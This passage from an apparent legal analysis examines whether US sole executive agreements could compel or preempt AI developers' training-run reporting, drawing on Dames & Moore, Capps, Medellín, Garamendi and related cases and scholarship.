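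Both majority opinions describe the President as the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, a phrase the Court had used in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* the year before *Belmont*. Nelson argues that the Court could have relied only on the President's power to recognize foreign governments. She thinks the Court's choice of the broader phrase in effect allowed Presidents to make whatever agreements they liked.

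The language does read that way, but a company has a good argument against that reading. Both cases involved a conflict between federal and state policy. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the Court relied largely on the powers of the national government as a whole and did not directly address how the President and Congress divide them. A developer resisting a federal reporting order would raise that question. An AI agreement also would not normally involve recognizing a government.

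The two decisions alarmed many people and helped prompt an unsuccessful campaign in the 1950s to amend the Constitution. A typical draft, printed by Justia, would have let Congress regulate all executive agreements and made treaties domestic law only through legislation.

### Dames & Moore's claim against Iran

Dames & Moore, a US engineering company, had a contract with Iran's atomic energy organization to study sites for a nuclear power plant and said Iran had not paid. On November 4, 1979, Iranian revolutionaries seized the US embassy in Tehran and took the staff hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and froze Iranian government property in the United States.

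The freeze affected every creditor of Iran. Under Treasury Department regulations, a court order against Iranian property was void unless the Department had licensed it. The Department soon issued a general license that let creditors sue Iran and obtain attachments, which are court orders that tie up a defendant's property so that the plaintiff can collect if it wins. The Department kept the power to revoke the license.

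Dames & Moore sued on December 19. A student case brief, StudyBuddy Pro's *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, gives the company's claim as $3,436,694.30 plus interest. The defendants included the Iranian government, its atomic energy organization and several Iranian banks, and the trial court attached some of their property.

The hostage crisis ended with the Algiers Accords of January 1981, which Algeria brokered and Carter concluded without Congress. Iran released the hostages, and the United States promised to end all lawsuits by Americans against Iran in US courts, to cancel the attachments and judgments they had won, and to transfer Iranian assets out of US banks. The two governments created an arbitration tribunal, now in The Hague, to replace the lawsuits, and set aside $1 billion of Iran's money to pay the tribunal's awards.

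Two sets of executive orders carried out the Accords:

- On January 19, his last full day in office, Carter canceled creditors' rights in the frozen property and ordered the banks that held Iranian assets to transfer them to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.
- On February 24, President Ronald Reagan suspended claims that could go to the tribunal, declaring that they "shall have no legal effect" in pending US cases. (Nelson attributes this order to Carter, but he had left office by then.)

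On February 18, between the two dates, Dames & Moore won its case on summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. The company tried to collect and got as far as the announcement of a sheriff's sale of Iranian property in Washington State, but on May 28 the trial court halted enforcement because of the orders.

By then the company was also suing the US government and the Treasury Secretary, Donald Regan, to block the orders. The trial court dismissed that suit on the merits, but temporarily barred the government from moving property that the company had attached. The United States had promised Iran that it would move the assets by July 19. The Supreme Court took the case without waiting for an appeals court and decided it on July 2, nine weeks after the company sued.

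### What IEEPA authorized

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, avoided the "sole organ" language and used Justice Jackson's three categories from the steel seizure case. For each order, he asked what Congress had done.

The orders that canceled attachments and moved assets were easier to justify. IEEPA lets the President "nullify" and "void" rights in property in which a foreign country has an interest, and compel the transfer of such property. Because Congress had specifically authorized both steps, presidential power was at its maximum. The President also took no secure right from Dames & Moore, since its attachments had always depended on a license that the government could revoke.

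This part of the case is the most relevant to a reporting duty, although lawyers cite it less often than the part on claims. Of the parties to these three cases and the others covered by the orders, the banks come closest to companies that a President ordered to do something new. They had to send large sums to the Federal Reserve at a time the government chose. The Court relied on a statute that applied because the money was Iran's. It did not hold that the Accords or the President's foreign affairs powers were enough to require the transfers. A US developer's records of its own training runs are not obviously foreign property.

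### The suspension of claims

The order suspending lawsuits had no statute behind it. The Court considered two candidates and rejected both.

IEEPA covers transactions in foreign property. The Court reasoned that a suit for breach of contract tries to establish that Iran owes money and does not in itself involve any particular Iranian property, even if the winner later tries to seize some. The Court did not think the Hostage Act of 1868 applied to the Iranian crisis either. The Act's wording is broad, letting the President use such means as he thinks necessary, short of war, to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. But Congress passed it because some countries were refusing to recognize the citizenship of naturalized Americans and were holding them when they traveled.

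That left the President in Jackson's middle category, the "zone of twilight". Rehnquist wrote that the two statutes were still relevant in a "looser sense", because they showed that Congress accepted broad executive action in emergencies of this kind. He also wrote that Congress's failure to delegate a power does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security.

The Court then turned to history and found that Congress had long accepted the settlement of claims by executive agreement:

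- Presidents had settled claims this way since the *Wilmington Packet*. They made at least eighty such agreements between 1817 and 1917, and at least ten binding settlements after 1952.
- In the International Claims Settlement Act of 1949, Congress set up a procedure for distributing the money from settlements. Its members evidently expected Presidents to go on making them.
- When Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977, a Senate report stated that nothing in the act should impede the settlement of US citizens' claims against foreign countries.
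- Congress had rejected several proposals to limit the President's power to make executive agreements, including settlements.

The Court upheld the suspension on this basis. It stressed that the settlement was a necessary part of resolving a major foreign policy dispute, and that the tribunal gave claimants another place to bring their claims. It said it was not deciding that the President has unlimited power to settle claims, and it left for later the question of whether the government owed Dames & Moore compensation.

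Nelson calls the decision "staggering". In her view, it let the President take cases away from the courts. She also argues that its method could make almost any presidential action count as authorized, because a judge can nearly always find a related statute or a period of congressional silence. Harold Koh, a foreign relations law scholar she cites, thought the decision undercut the steel seizure case.

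Rehnquist answered the objection about courts by writing that the President had changed the substantive law that applied to the lawsuit and had not removed the courts' jurisdiction. A court could still hear the case but would have to find that the claim had no present legal effect. This technical distinction is reasonable, though it would have been little help to a company with a judgment it could not collect. Nelson's other objection, about silence, is harder to dismiss.

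### The test for practice

The Supreme Court has never set out a checklist for deciding when presidential practice is strong enough. The usual starting point is Justice Felix Frankfurter's concurrence in the steel seizure case. He wrote that a systematic and unbroken practice, which Presidents have long pursued with Congress's knowledge and without challenge, can serve as a "gloss" on the executive power. Practice is therefore evidence of what the Constitution means and not an extra source of power, since, as the Court repeated in *Medellín*, a President's authority must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution.

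*Dames & Moore* shows what a lawyer should look for, and the length of the practice is the easiest thing to check. By 1981 presidents had been settling claims regularly for 182 years, so the Court did not have to decide how few examples would be enough.

Similarity is more contentious because it depends on how broadly one describes the practice. Dames & Moore argued that the older settlements were a poor guide because foreign states had then been largely immune from suit. In the company's view, Congress had taken away the President's power to settle claims against foreign states by opening US courts to many of those claims in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the act had changed when people could sue foreign states but not the President's power to settle claims against them. The earlier settlements thus did not have to match exactly, but they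 all resolved US nationals' claims against foreign governments.

Congress must also have known about the practice. It clearly knew about claims settlements, since it legislated on how to divide the proceeds. Secret agreements would be much weaker evidence, because Congress cannot accept a practice it does not know about. The monthly reports under the Case-Zablocki Act could therefore help the executive in the long run, by making it easier to argue that Congress knew about a type of agreement and did not object.

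The most disputed point is what counts as opposition from Congress. The Congressional Research Service identifies three things that the Court has treated as signs of acceptance: broad statutes in related areas, a lack of protest when Presidents repeatedly act, and bills, considered but not passed, that would have limited the power. Unpassed bills are weak evidence of acceptance, because a bill can fail when the session ends or members disagree about details, and a President can veto any bill that does pass. If courts treat inaction as acceptance, Congress may need a two-thirds vote in each house to show that it objects.

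The Court also cited IEEPA selectively in 1981. It relied on a provision that lets the President keep foreign property frozen because of claims after an emergency ends. As the Congressional Research Service notes, it did not mention Congress's qualification that Congress could itself end the emergency and the controls with it.

Finally, Dames & Moore had a substitute forum. It could no longer pursue its claim in US court, but it could take the claim to a tribunal that had money to pay awards and has since awarded US claimants more than $2.5 billion. A substitute matters when a President takes away a legal remedy, but no case requires one every time the government relies on past practice. For a reporting duty, the nearest equivalent might be a chance to object to an official or a judge before the government sends a company's data abroad, but no court has considered that.

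### Noel Canning and Zivotofsky

The Supreme Court has since relied on practice in two important cases, neither of which concerned an agreement. They show that practice can decide a case for or against a President and can sometimes override a statute.

In *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* (2014), a soft drink bottler challenged a Board ruling against it in a union dispute. The company argued that three of the Board's members did not validly hold office because President Barack Obama had appointed them without Senate confirmation during a three-day break in January 2012. The Constitution lets the President fill vacancies during "the Recess of the Senate", but its text does not specify how long a recess must be.

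The majority gave significant weight to the past practice of Presidents and the Senate. On the broad questions this helped the executive. Presidents had for many decades made appointments during breaks in the middle of a Senate session, and the Court accepted the power even though the practice had become common long after the founding. But Presidents had hardly ever used a break of less than ten days, so the Court held that such a break is presumptively too short. The appointments were therefore invalid, and so was the order against the bottler. A company may therefore concede that Presidents have long done something similar and still win by showing that they have never gone this far.

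*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) concerned a federal statute that let US citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as the place of birth on their passports. The State Department refused to do this because of its long-standing policy of not taking sides on who was sovereign over the city. Since the President was refusing to follow a statute, he could win only if he alone had the power to recognize foreign states.

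Five Justices found that it did and relied heavily on history. Presidents and Congress had both taken part in some past decisions on recognition, but the majority read these episodes as either acceptance by Congress or a President's choice to consult. The majority found it most striking that Congress had never before passed a statute contradicting a President's formal decision on recognition.

The Congressional Research Service observes that, on this reading, only a direct conflict seems to count as Congress asserting itself. That reading favors Presidents, but the majority limited its decision to recognition and declined to address the executive's claim to hold most of the nation's foreign affairs powers. Congress has also legislated on foreign commerce since the beginning, so a developer could cite many statutes from the historical record on regulating companies.

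### How the Court read Dames & Moore in 2026

The government tried to extend *Dames & Moore* (1981) in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, citing it to defend its reading of IEEPA. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh invoked *Dames & Moore* in his dissent.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) "offers no support" for the dissent's position. He called the earlier decision "exceedingly narrow" and noted that it had nothing to do with tariffs or with the President's power under IEEPA to "regulate". A footnote lists five passages in which the 1981 Court stressed how narrow its decision was, including its statement that it laid down no general guidelines for other situations. Roberts added that this was "not quite 'no, no, a thousand times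 no'" but should have been enough to dissuade the dissent from relying on the case. Six Justices joined the part of the opinion containing these remarks, which makes it part of the opinion of the Court. The part that applied the major questions doctrine had only three votes.

In *Learning Resources*, the Court did not overrule *Dames & Moore* or cast doubt on claims settlement. The decision mainly affects the "looser sense" in which the 1981 opinion used IEEPA. The Court found then that the statute did not authorize the suspension of claims but still counted it in the President's favor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) also describes. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts instead cited *Dames & Moore* for the lesson that courts must pay close attention to IEEPA's text. A government lawyer who conceded that no statute authorized a reporting order,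 but argued that IEEPA's general purpose supported it, would now have a harder time.

A developer can push this argument only so far. In *Learning Resources*, the tariff case, the government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the outcome depended on the statute. In a case about an AI agreement, the government would presumably claim some constitutional power over foreign affairs, and *Learning Resources* does not decide how much weight that claim would carry.

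Another passage in the Supreme Court's opinion may be more useful to companies. No President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in almost fifty years, and the Court called this "strong evidence" that the statute gave no such power. The Court was interpreting a statute, not the Constitution, but its reasoning resembles the practice test in reverse. If Presidents have never used a supposed power, even when it would have been convenient, a court has some reason to doubt that they have it.

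### Is there a practice of making companies report?

No President appears to have required US companies to report on or limit their own technology on the basis of an executive agreement alone. When the government has imposed such duties, it has cited statutes. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through an informal committee, known as CoCom, on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc, and the US government enforced the lists against US exporters under export control statutes. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and had no connection to an international agreement.

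The government would probably describe the practice more broadly. Presidents have made thousands of executive agreements, some of which have changed the legal position of private parties, and Congress has left most of them alone. Described that broadly, the practice has a long history, but it would support almost any order to anyone. The 1981 Court looked more narrowly at settlements of claims, and its opinion, as the Congressional Research Service notes, did not address whether the President's independent power to make agreements extends beyond them.

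Congress has also been much less passive outside claims settlement, passing statutes on how Presidents may make agreements about trade, fisheries, debt relief and nuclear cooperation. Nuclear cooperation is probably the closest to AI, since it concerns sensitive technology that private companies develop and sell. Most nuclear cooperation agreements can take effect unless Congress votes to block them within a set period. An AI developer could cite this as evidence that Congress expects a say in agreements on strategically important technology.

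Under an AI agreement, the US government would obtain information from companies and give it to another government, and these two steps need separate treatment. Presidents have always exchanged information with foreign governments, so a President who lawfully held developers' reports could make a fair case for sharing them, subject to any confidentiality statute. Claims settlement is a weak analogy for obtaining the information from companies, because the suspension in Dames & Moore took away the company's remedy against Iran but did not require it to write or disclose anything or open its offices to anyone.

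These precedents would fit one kind of AI dispute. Suppose a US developer sued a Chinese state agency for stealing a model's parameters, and the President suspended the suit as part of a wider agreement with China that also set up an arbitration panel. A court would probably treat this like the Algiers Accords, and the developer would probably lose. The analogy would be weaker if the defendant were a private Chinese company, though in *Garamendi* (2003), a case about state law, the Court treated agreements on claims against foreign companies in much the same way.

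A President could try to start a practice of requiring reports, but the first order would have no history to rely on. Voluntary reporting would not create that history, because the President would not have exercised any power to compel developers and Congress would have had nothing to oppose. If a President did issue a compulsory order under an AI agreement, and Congress held hearings and then did nothing, the government would cite that silence in court, as it could in 1981. But it would have only months of acquiescence and no earlier examples.

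## Agreements that courts refused to enforce

The claims settlements took away a company's remedy or decided who could collect money already owed. In a case about Canadian seed potatoes, the government tried to enforce something closer to a reporting duty. It sued a US importer for damages, alleging that the importer had not acted as an executive agreement required. The government lost in every court, and an appeals court held that the agreement was void because it conflicted with a statute. Half a century later, in a case about a Texas death sentence, the Supreme Court refused to enforce an international obligation because the underlying treaties were not self-executing. It also held that the President could not make the obligation enforceable by issuing a memorandum.

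### The potato agreement with Canada

In 1948 the potato crops in the United States and Canada were among the largest on record. Congress had committed the government to supporting the price of American potatoes at 90 percent of "parity", a benchmark set by formula, which it did by buying what growers could not sell at that price. Canadian potatoes were cheap enough that importers made a profit even after paying the tariff and freight. For each imported potato that Americans ate, the government could have to buy another American one.

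The Agricultural Act of 1948 set out a procedure for limiting imports. If the President believed that imports were interfering with the program, he was to have the Tariff Commission investigate, with notice and a hearing for interested parties. If he then found interference, he could limit the imports by proclamation, but not to less than half the amount imported during a representative earlier period.

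The administration skipped all of this and instead exchanged notes with Canada. The Acting Secretary of State and the Canadian ambassador did so on November 23, 1948, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc* (1955) reprints the notes. Canada promised to stop exporting table potatoes to the United States, except to Alaska, and to allow seed potato exports only to certain states and only just before planting time. Each Canadian exporter had to include a contract clause in which the US importer promised that the potatoes would not be used as food. In return, the United States promised not to impose quotas or fees on 1948-crop potatoes exported under this system, or extra duties to offset Canada's price support.

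Guy W. Capps, Inc., of Norfolk, Virginia, bought 48,544 hundred-pound bags of seed potatoes from an exporter on Prince Edward Island that December. It telegraphed the exporter that they were "for planting in Florida and Georgia", then sold the shipment to the purchasing arm of A&P, a grocery chain. In January 1951 the government sued for about $150,000, its estimate of what it had spent on American potatoes because people ate the Canadian ones instead.

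The government argued that the telegram was a contractual promise to the exporter, made for the benefit of the United States, and that the United States could therefore sue when Capps broke it. It did not claim that the agreement itself imposed a duty on Capps. So even in the closest precedent for enforcing an executive agreement against a domestic company, the government relied on a private contract.

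### Why the government lost

The trial judge refused to dismiss the suit, reasoning that the agreement had the force of law although it was not a treaty. After hearing the government's evidence, he directed a verdict for Capps because the government had not proved a breach.

In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), the Fourth Circuit disagreed with the trial judge about the evidence. Chief Judge John Parker wrote that he had little difficulty seeing both a breach and damage to the United States, but he ruled for the company on two legal grounds.

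The first was the conflict with the Agricultural Act. Congress had set a procedure for restricting imports that threatened the price program, but the government had made no investigation, findings or proclamation. The agreement also shut out Canadian table potatoes completely, although the Act did not allow a cut of more than half. Parker held that the conflict made the agreement void and the contract based on it unenforceable.

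The government argued that the President had made the agreement under his inherent powers and needed no statute. Parker answered that the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, and he cited the steel seizure case, which the Supreme Court had decided the year before. Canada was the one restricting the trade, but Parker wrote that the executive may not "by-pass congressional limitations" by arranging for a foreign country to regulate the trade through its export controls.

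Parker's other ground was that the government had no right to sue. He treated the case as "essentially a breach of a trade regulation" rather than a breach of contract, and held that the government could not recover damages for such a breach unless Congress had expressly authorized it to.

For an AI developer, the more useful ground is probably that no statute let the government sue. That ground applies even if Congress has been silent, whereas the conflict ground needs a statute that covers the same subject, and Parker left open what a President could do by trade agreement if Congress had not acted. If the President promised China reports from US developers, and a developer refused to file one, the government would have to point to a statute that let it sue. It could reply that it had no such statute when it sued for the Russian money in *Belmont* and *Pink*. But in those cases it was collecting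 property that the Soviet Union had assigned to it, which is an ordinary kind of lawsuit, rather than seeking damages because a company had failed to follow a policy.

### What is left of the potato case

The Supreme Court took the case to consider these questions if necessary, but in 1955 it affirmed the result only because the government had not proved a breach. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the Court did not rest its decision on any other ground. Capps had sold bags labeled as seed potatoes, in planting season, to companies that normally dealt in them. The best evidence of diversion was that a grocery in St. Augustine, Florida, had sold ten pounds to two women who appeared to be housewives.

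The Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, so courts outside that circuit don't have to follow it. Several of the largest AI developers are in California, which belongs to a different circuit. The reasoning still has some influence. When the customs appeals court later upheld President Nixon's import surcharge in *United States v. Yoshida*, it cited the Fourth Circuit for the rule that a President must avoid conflict with statutes already governing the subject.

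The Supreme Court's narrow ruling also shows why an agreement's wording matters. The Court read Capps's promise in light of how the seed trade normally worked, and found nothing to suggest that an importer had to take "extraordinary affirmative steps" to stop people eating the potatoes. A developer that had signed a general promise to "support transparency" about training runs could expect a similar reading, so the government would have trouble proving a breach if the developer had done what developers usually do.

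Three days after the exchange of notes, Canada's Privy Council added potatoes to the list of goods that needed an export permit, so Canadian exporters were legally required to comply. Canada also promised to compile the names and addresses of the buyers on the permits and send them to Washington, which it could do because its own law made exporters apply for permits. Under an agreement on training reports, the United States would be in Canada's position. It would have to get information from its own companies, and it would need a law like the one Canada used.

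### The treaty that did not bind Texas

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the leading modern U.S. Supreme Court decision on international promises that do not become domestic law. José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row for two murders committed in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, but they did not. He did not object until after his trial and first appeal, which was too late under Texas procedure.

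Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague. In 2004 the court held that the United States had violated the Convention in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and had to have their convictions and sentences reviewed regardless of such state rules. In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would comply "by having State courts give effect to the decision", but the Texas courts declined to do so.

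All sides agreed that the judgment bound the United States internationally. Whether it was also law in Texas depended on the treaties under which the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction and agreed to obey its judgments. The main provision was Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions.

Chief Justice John Roberts read that phrase as a promise that governments would act later through their political branches. Article 94 does not say that a country "shall" or "must" comply, nor does it address domestic courts. Its only remedy is for the other country to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Medellín and his supporters also could not name any country that treated the court's judgments as binding in its domestic courts.

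An agreement on AI reporting could easily have the same features. Diplomats would find it natural to write that each party "undertakes to ensure" that its developers report, and to send disputes to a joint committee. Both choices would suggest that the parties expected further domestic action. A US court might also look at how the other country had carried out the agreement. If China had issued a regulation to implement it, that would suggest that neither side thought the text was enough by itself.

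### The President's memorandum

The Bush administration agreed that the judgment was not automatically domestic law but maintained that the memorandum had made it so. Its main argument was that the treaties, by creating an obligation, implicitly authorized the President to carry it out.

Roberts answered that Congress is responsible for turning a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. He put the memorandum in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories, where the President acts against the will of Congress. The Senate had consented to the treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect of their own, so a President who used them to make domestic law was contradicting the Senate. The government pointed out that Congress had not objected when Presidents dealt with earlier judgments of the same court. Roberts replied that Congress's silence can help a President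 only where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In any case, no President had used those earlier judgments to make domestic law.

The government's responses in those cases are a fair guide to a President's options. After a 1984 ruling on the sea boundary with Canada, a federal agency issued a rule that followed the new line. When the international court ruled for German prisoners in 2001, the State Department sent letters encouraging the states to consider the Convention in clemency decisions. In the 1998 case of a Paraguayan facing execution in Virginia, the Secretary of State asked the governor for a delay, and the government told the Supreme Court that it had "only persuasion" available. A President who had made a promise about AI reports would have much the same choice between issuing a rule under an existing statute and asking firms to comply.

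As a fallback, the administration relied on the President's power to settle international claims. Roberts wrote that the claims cases involve "a narrow set of circumstances" in which executive agreements settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals. Those cases depended on long practice, but the government itself had called the memorandum "unprecedented" and could not identify another presidential directive to state courts.

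No Justice voted to uphold the memorandum. Roberts wrote for a five-Justice majority. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed only with the result and thought the case was closer than the majority did. The three dissenters would have enforced the judgment through the treaties and did not decide what the memorandum could do. Texas executed Medellín that August.

A government lawyer defending an AI agreement would have good grounds for distinguishing Medellín v. Texas. Bush had not made an agreement with Mexico, so the Court was considering only a presidential directive. The directive would also have reopened final criminal judgments, which the Court regarded as close to the core of state authority. Training reports have little to do with criminal judgments. In a footnote, Roberts also left open the possibility that a President could displace state law under a ratified treaty.

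The Court's reasoning is harder to distinguish than the facts of the case. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a treaty obligation can be given domestic effect in two ways, through a self-executing treaty or an act of Congress, and that both require the President and legislators to act together. The President makes a sole executive agreement without legislators.

### Senate consent may not be enough

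If the President sent an AI agreement to the Senate and 67 senators voted for it, it would be a treaty and part of the supreme law of the land, but under *Medellín* developers might still have no duty to report.

To bind domestic firms, the treaty would have to address them directly. A clause providing that "any person who begins a training run above the threshold shall report it to the Department of Commerce within thirty days" would have a fair chance of being self-executing. A clause in which "each party shall adopt measures to require reports" would almost certainly not be, despite the word "shall", because it leaves the measures for later. The Senate would also have to consent to the treaty as self-executing, and senators who worry about federal power often attach an understanding that a treaty is not. Even with the first clause, the government would need a penalty, and the lower courts'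 view of criminal liability suggests that only Congress can create one.

A non-self-executing treaty could even leave the President worse off in one respect. If the Senate consented to such a treaty on training reports, Congress passed no statute, and the President ordered developers to report, relying on the treaty, *Medellín* would put that order in the weakest category. Without the treaty, if Congress had done nothing about the subject, the order might have fallen in the uncertain middle category. The treaty would give the President no new power, though he could still use any statute that independently authorized the reports.

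The Court also noted a presumption that international agreements, even self-executing ones, do not give private parties a right to sue. A rival developer or a citizen therefore probably could not use the treaty to force a company to report.

### The Restatement of 1987

Scholars disagree about how much domestic force a valid sole executive agreement has. The broadest view is in the American Law Institute's previous restatement, the *Restatement (Third)* of 1987. Nelson quotes it as allowing the President to make an agreement on his own authority about "any matter that falls within his independent powers". The *Restatement (Third)* treats such an agreement as the law of the land, superior to state law.

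The argument for this view is that a President sometimes has to make agreements to use his constitutional powers, and that agreements the Constitution permits him to make should count as law. Supporters quote John Jay, who wrote in *The Federalist* that constitutional acts of the executive are as legally valid as acts of the legislature. But Jay was defending treaties, which need the Senate's consent, so the quotation is weaker support than it looks.

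The *Restatement (Third)* rule is also limited to agreements that concern something within the President's own powers. Louis Henkin, who led the drafting, later wrote that some agreements need the Senate and some do not, and that nobody "has told us which are which". A developer could accept the rule and still argue that the President has no independent power to make private companies produce their records. Its best authority would be the steel seizure case, which held that the President could not take over steel mills in wartime without Congress. It is not obvious that signing an agreement with a foreign government would give him the power to demand a company's records.

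### Clark and Ramsey

Clark starts from that limit and objects to treating a sole agreement as a new source of federal power. In *Domesticating Sole Executive Agreements*, he argues that the Supreme Court justified its broader view with two precedents, the settlement of Americans' claims against foreign states and the agreement with the Soviet Union, and that their history shows neither supports a general power.

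Early practice gives Clark some support. In 1817 President James Monroe's administration agreed with Britain to limit warships on the Great Lakes. According to Nelson, Monroe first planned to rely on his power as commander in chief. A year later he asked the Senate whether he could make such an agreement alone or needed its consent, and the Senate consented. Monroe had doubts even though the agreement concerned his own navy, where his claim to act alone was about as strong as it could be. An agreement about private companies' computers would be much further from the President's own powers.

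Clark's rule against overriding existing legal rights fits the older settlements better than it fits *Dames & Moore*, which lower courts have to follow. Those settlements took away few rights that a US court would have enforced, but the company Dames & Moore lost the use of a judgment it had already won.

Ramsey argues in *The Supremacy Clause, Original Meaning, and Modern Law* that only the sources listed in the Supremacy Clause can displace state law, so a sole executive agreement should not. The Court has held otherwise in the claims cases, and Ramsey would keep those decisions as limited exceptions without adding to them. He thinks *Medellín* did this when it accepted the earlier decisions on agreements but would not extend them to a presidential policy that was not in any agreement.

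The scholars Henry Monaghan and Peter Strauss think an approach based on the text cannot work because too much modern law has departed from it. Ramsey replies that the departures are narrow enough to list, and that courts can accept them and still follow the text everywhere else. He does not object to ordinary agency regulations, and most people who share his view would not either. If Congress authorized an agency to collect training reports, he would consider the agency's rule valid.

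Developers cannot easily tell where Ramsey's exceptions end. *Medellín* can be read as distinguishing agreements from mere policies, in which case the government would win a dispute over an AI reporting agreement, or as distinguishing claims settlements from everything else, in which case the developer would win. The opinion's description of the claims cases refers specifically to the settlement of civil claims, which favors the second reading.

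Ramsey also disagrees with the Court on treaties. He thinks they should displace state law without qualification because the Constitution lists them as supreme law, and he suggests that the Court arguably departed from the text when it let state rules prevail over a non-self-executing treaty. His view would give Senate consent more weight than *Medellín* does and sole executive agreements less than the *Restatement (Third)* does.

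### When a sole agreement meets an earlier statute

The scholars mostly disagree about state law. A developer may care more about federal statutes, since Congress has passed many laws on what the government can demand from companies and how it can use the answers. The table shows which prevails in a US court if an agreement and a federal statute truly conflict.

| Kind of agreement | Against an earlier statute | Against a later statute |
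| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-executing treaty | The treaty | The statute |
| Treaty that is not self-executing | The statute | The statute |
| Executive agreement under a treaty | The agreement, if it is within the treaty's scope and self-executing | The statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Depends on the statute that authorized or approved it | The statute |
| Sole executive agreement | Unsettled, but probably the statute | The statute, unless the subject belongs to the President alone |

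The row on agreements under a treaty follows the reference article *Executive Agreements*, which explains that such an agreement has the same validity as its parent treaty. Congress can write its own rule for congressional-executive agreements. When it approved the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada in 2020, it provided that any provision inconsistent with US law would have no effect.

The law on sole agreements is uncertain because the Supreme Court has never decided the question. It could have done so in the potato case but ruled on the evidence instead. Mulligan says only that some executive agreements may rank with federal statutes and others may not.

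A court would be unlikely to let a sole executive agreement override an earlier act of Congress. The argument for the agreement is that it is supreme law just as a treaty is, so the usual rule should apply and the later of the two should prevail. But the president could then repeal a statute by signing a document with a foreign government, and Congress would need a new statute, probably passed over his veto, to restore the law. Even the State Department's manual requires such agreements to be consistent with valid legislation.

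The exception in the last row comes from *Zivotofsky*, the passport case. If an agreement concerned only the recognition of a foreign state, the President might again prevail over a conflicting statute. An agreement on training reports seems unlikely to qualify.

The two sides would probably argue mostly about whether the agreement conflicted with a statute. In the potato case, the Fourth Circuit found a conflict because Congress had laid down a procedure and the executive had bypassed it. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court found no conflict between a statute that had opened US courts to suits against foreign states and an order suspending such suits. Suppose a statute lets an agency survey technology companies if it keeps their answers confidential, and the President then agrees to give China the figures for each company's largest training runs. A developer would argue that Congress had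 already set the terms on which the government could obtain this information. The government would argue that the statute covers one kind of survey and does not address other ways of asking. Courts have accepted both kinds of argument, and much would depend on how detailed the statute was.

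## Executive agreements against state law

Even if an executive agreement cannot make a developer report to the federal government, it might still excuse the developer from reporting to a state. This would be preemption, in which federal law or policy displaces state law. Preemption is much easier than commanding a firm because a court only has to stop a state official from enforcing state law, so the government doesn't need penalties, inspectors or a statute that lets it sue. In *Belmont* and *Pink*, the agreement with the Soviet Union overrode New York's rules on who got the money. The Supreme Court went further in 2003, in a case about a state law that made companies disclose information.

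### California's insurance law

The Supreme Court's *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned life insurance policies that European Jews held before and during the Second World War. The Nazi government seized the value of many of these policies. After the war, insurers often refused to pay on the rest, saying a policy had lapsed or never existed. In the 1990s, survivors and their heirs brought class actions in US courts against companies that had done business in Nazi Germany.

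In July 2000 President Bill Clinton and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder signed an agreement to deal with these claims. Germany would create a foundation with 10 billion marks, half of it from German companies, to compensate victims. In any Nazi-era suit against a German company, the US government would tell the court that its foreign policy interests favored the foundation as the only forum. It would also use its "best efforts" to get state and local governments to respect the foundation's exclusive role. Insurance claims would go through a voluntary international commission that insurers, Jewish organizations, Israel and US state insurance commissioners had formed in 1998.

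California had already passed a law in 1999 that required any insurer doing business in the state to disclose the details of every policy that it, or any company now related to it, had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The state would publish the details in a registry and suspend the license of any insurer that did not comply. Stuart Eizenstat, the Deputy Treasury Secretary, wrote to California officials that the law was damaging the commission and could derail the deal with Germany. The state's insurance commissioner answered that insurers could disclose, leave California or lose their licenses. Several insurers and their trade association sued.

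### Five votes to four

The Supreme Court ruled for the insurers. Justice David Souter wrote that valid executive agreements can displace state law just as treaties can, and that the President may settle wartime claims against foreign companies as well as foreign states. He thought the case would have been straightforward if the agreements had expressly displaced laws like California's. They did not, so the insurers had to argue that California's law interfered with the policy behind the agreements.

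For that argument they relied on *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), in which the Court struck down an Oregon law that stopped foreigners from inheriting property if their own government might confiscate it. The majority suggested that a state law with more than an incidental effect on foreign relations is invalid even if the federal government has done nothing on the subject (*field preemption*). Justice John Harlan agreed with the result but thought that states could legislate in areas of their "traditional competence" unless their laws conflicted with an actual federal policy (*conflict preemption*). Souter found that California's law failed even on Harlan's view, so he did not choose between the two.

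Souter found that the federal government and California conflicted over method, writing that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves." Both wanted insurers to pay, but the President had tried to persuade European companies to disclose and settle voluntarily, in a way that respected European privacy laws. California threatened their licenses and demanded far more information than the commission did.

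He added that any doubt would have to be resolved against California because the state's interest was weak. A state may require disclosure to protect consumers, but this law covered only policies sold in Europe, to people in Europe, at least 55 years earlier. He also noted that Congress had passed none of the similar bills its members had introduced and had not objected to the President's policy.

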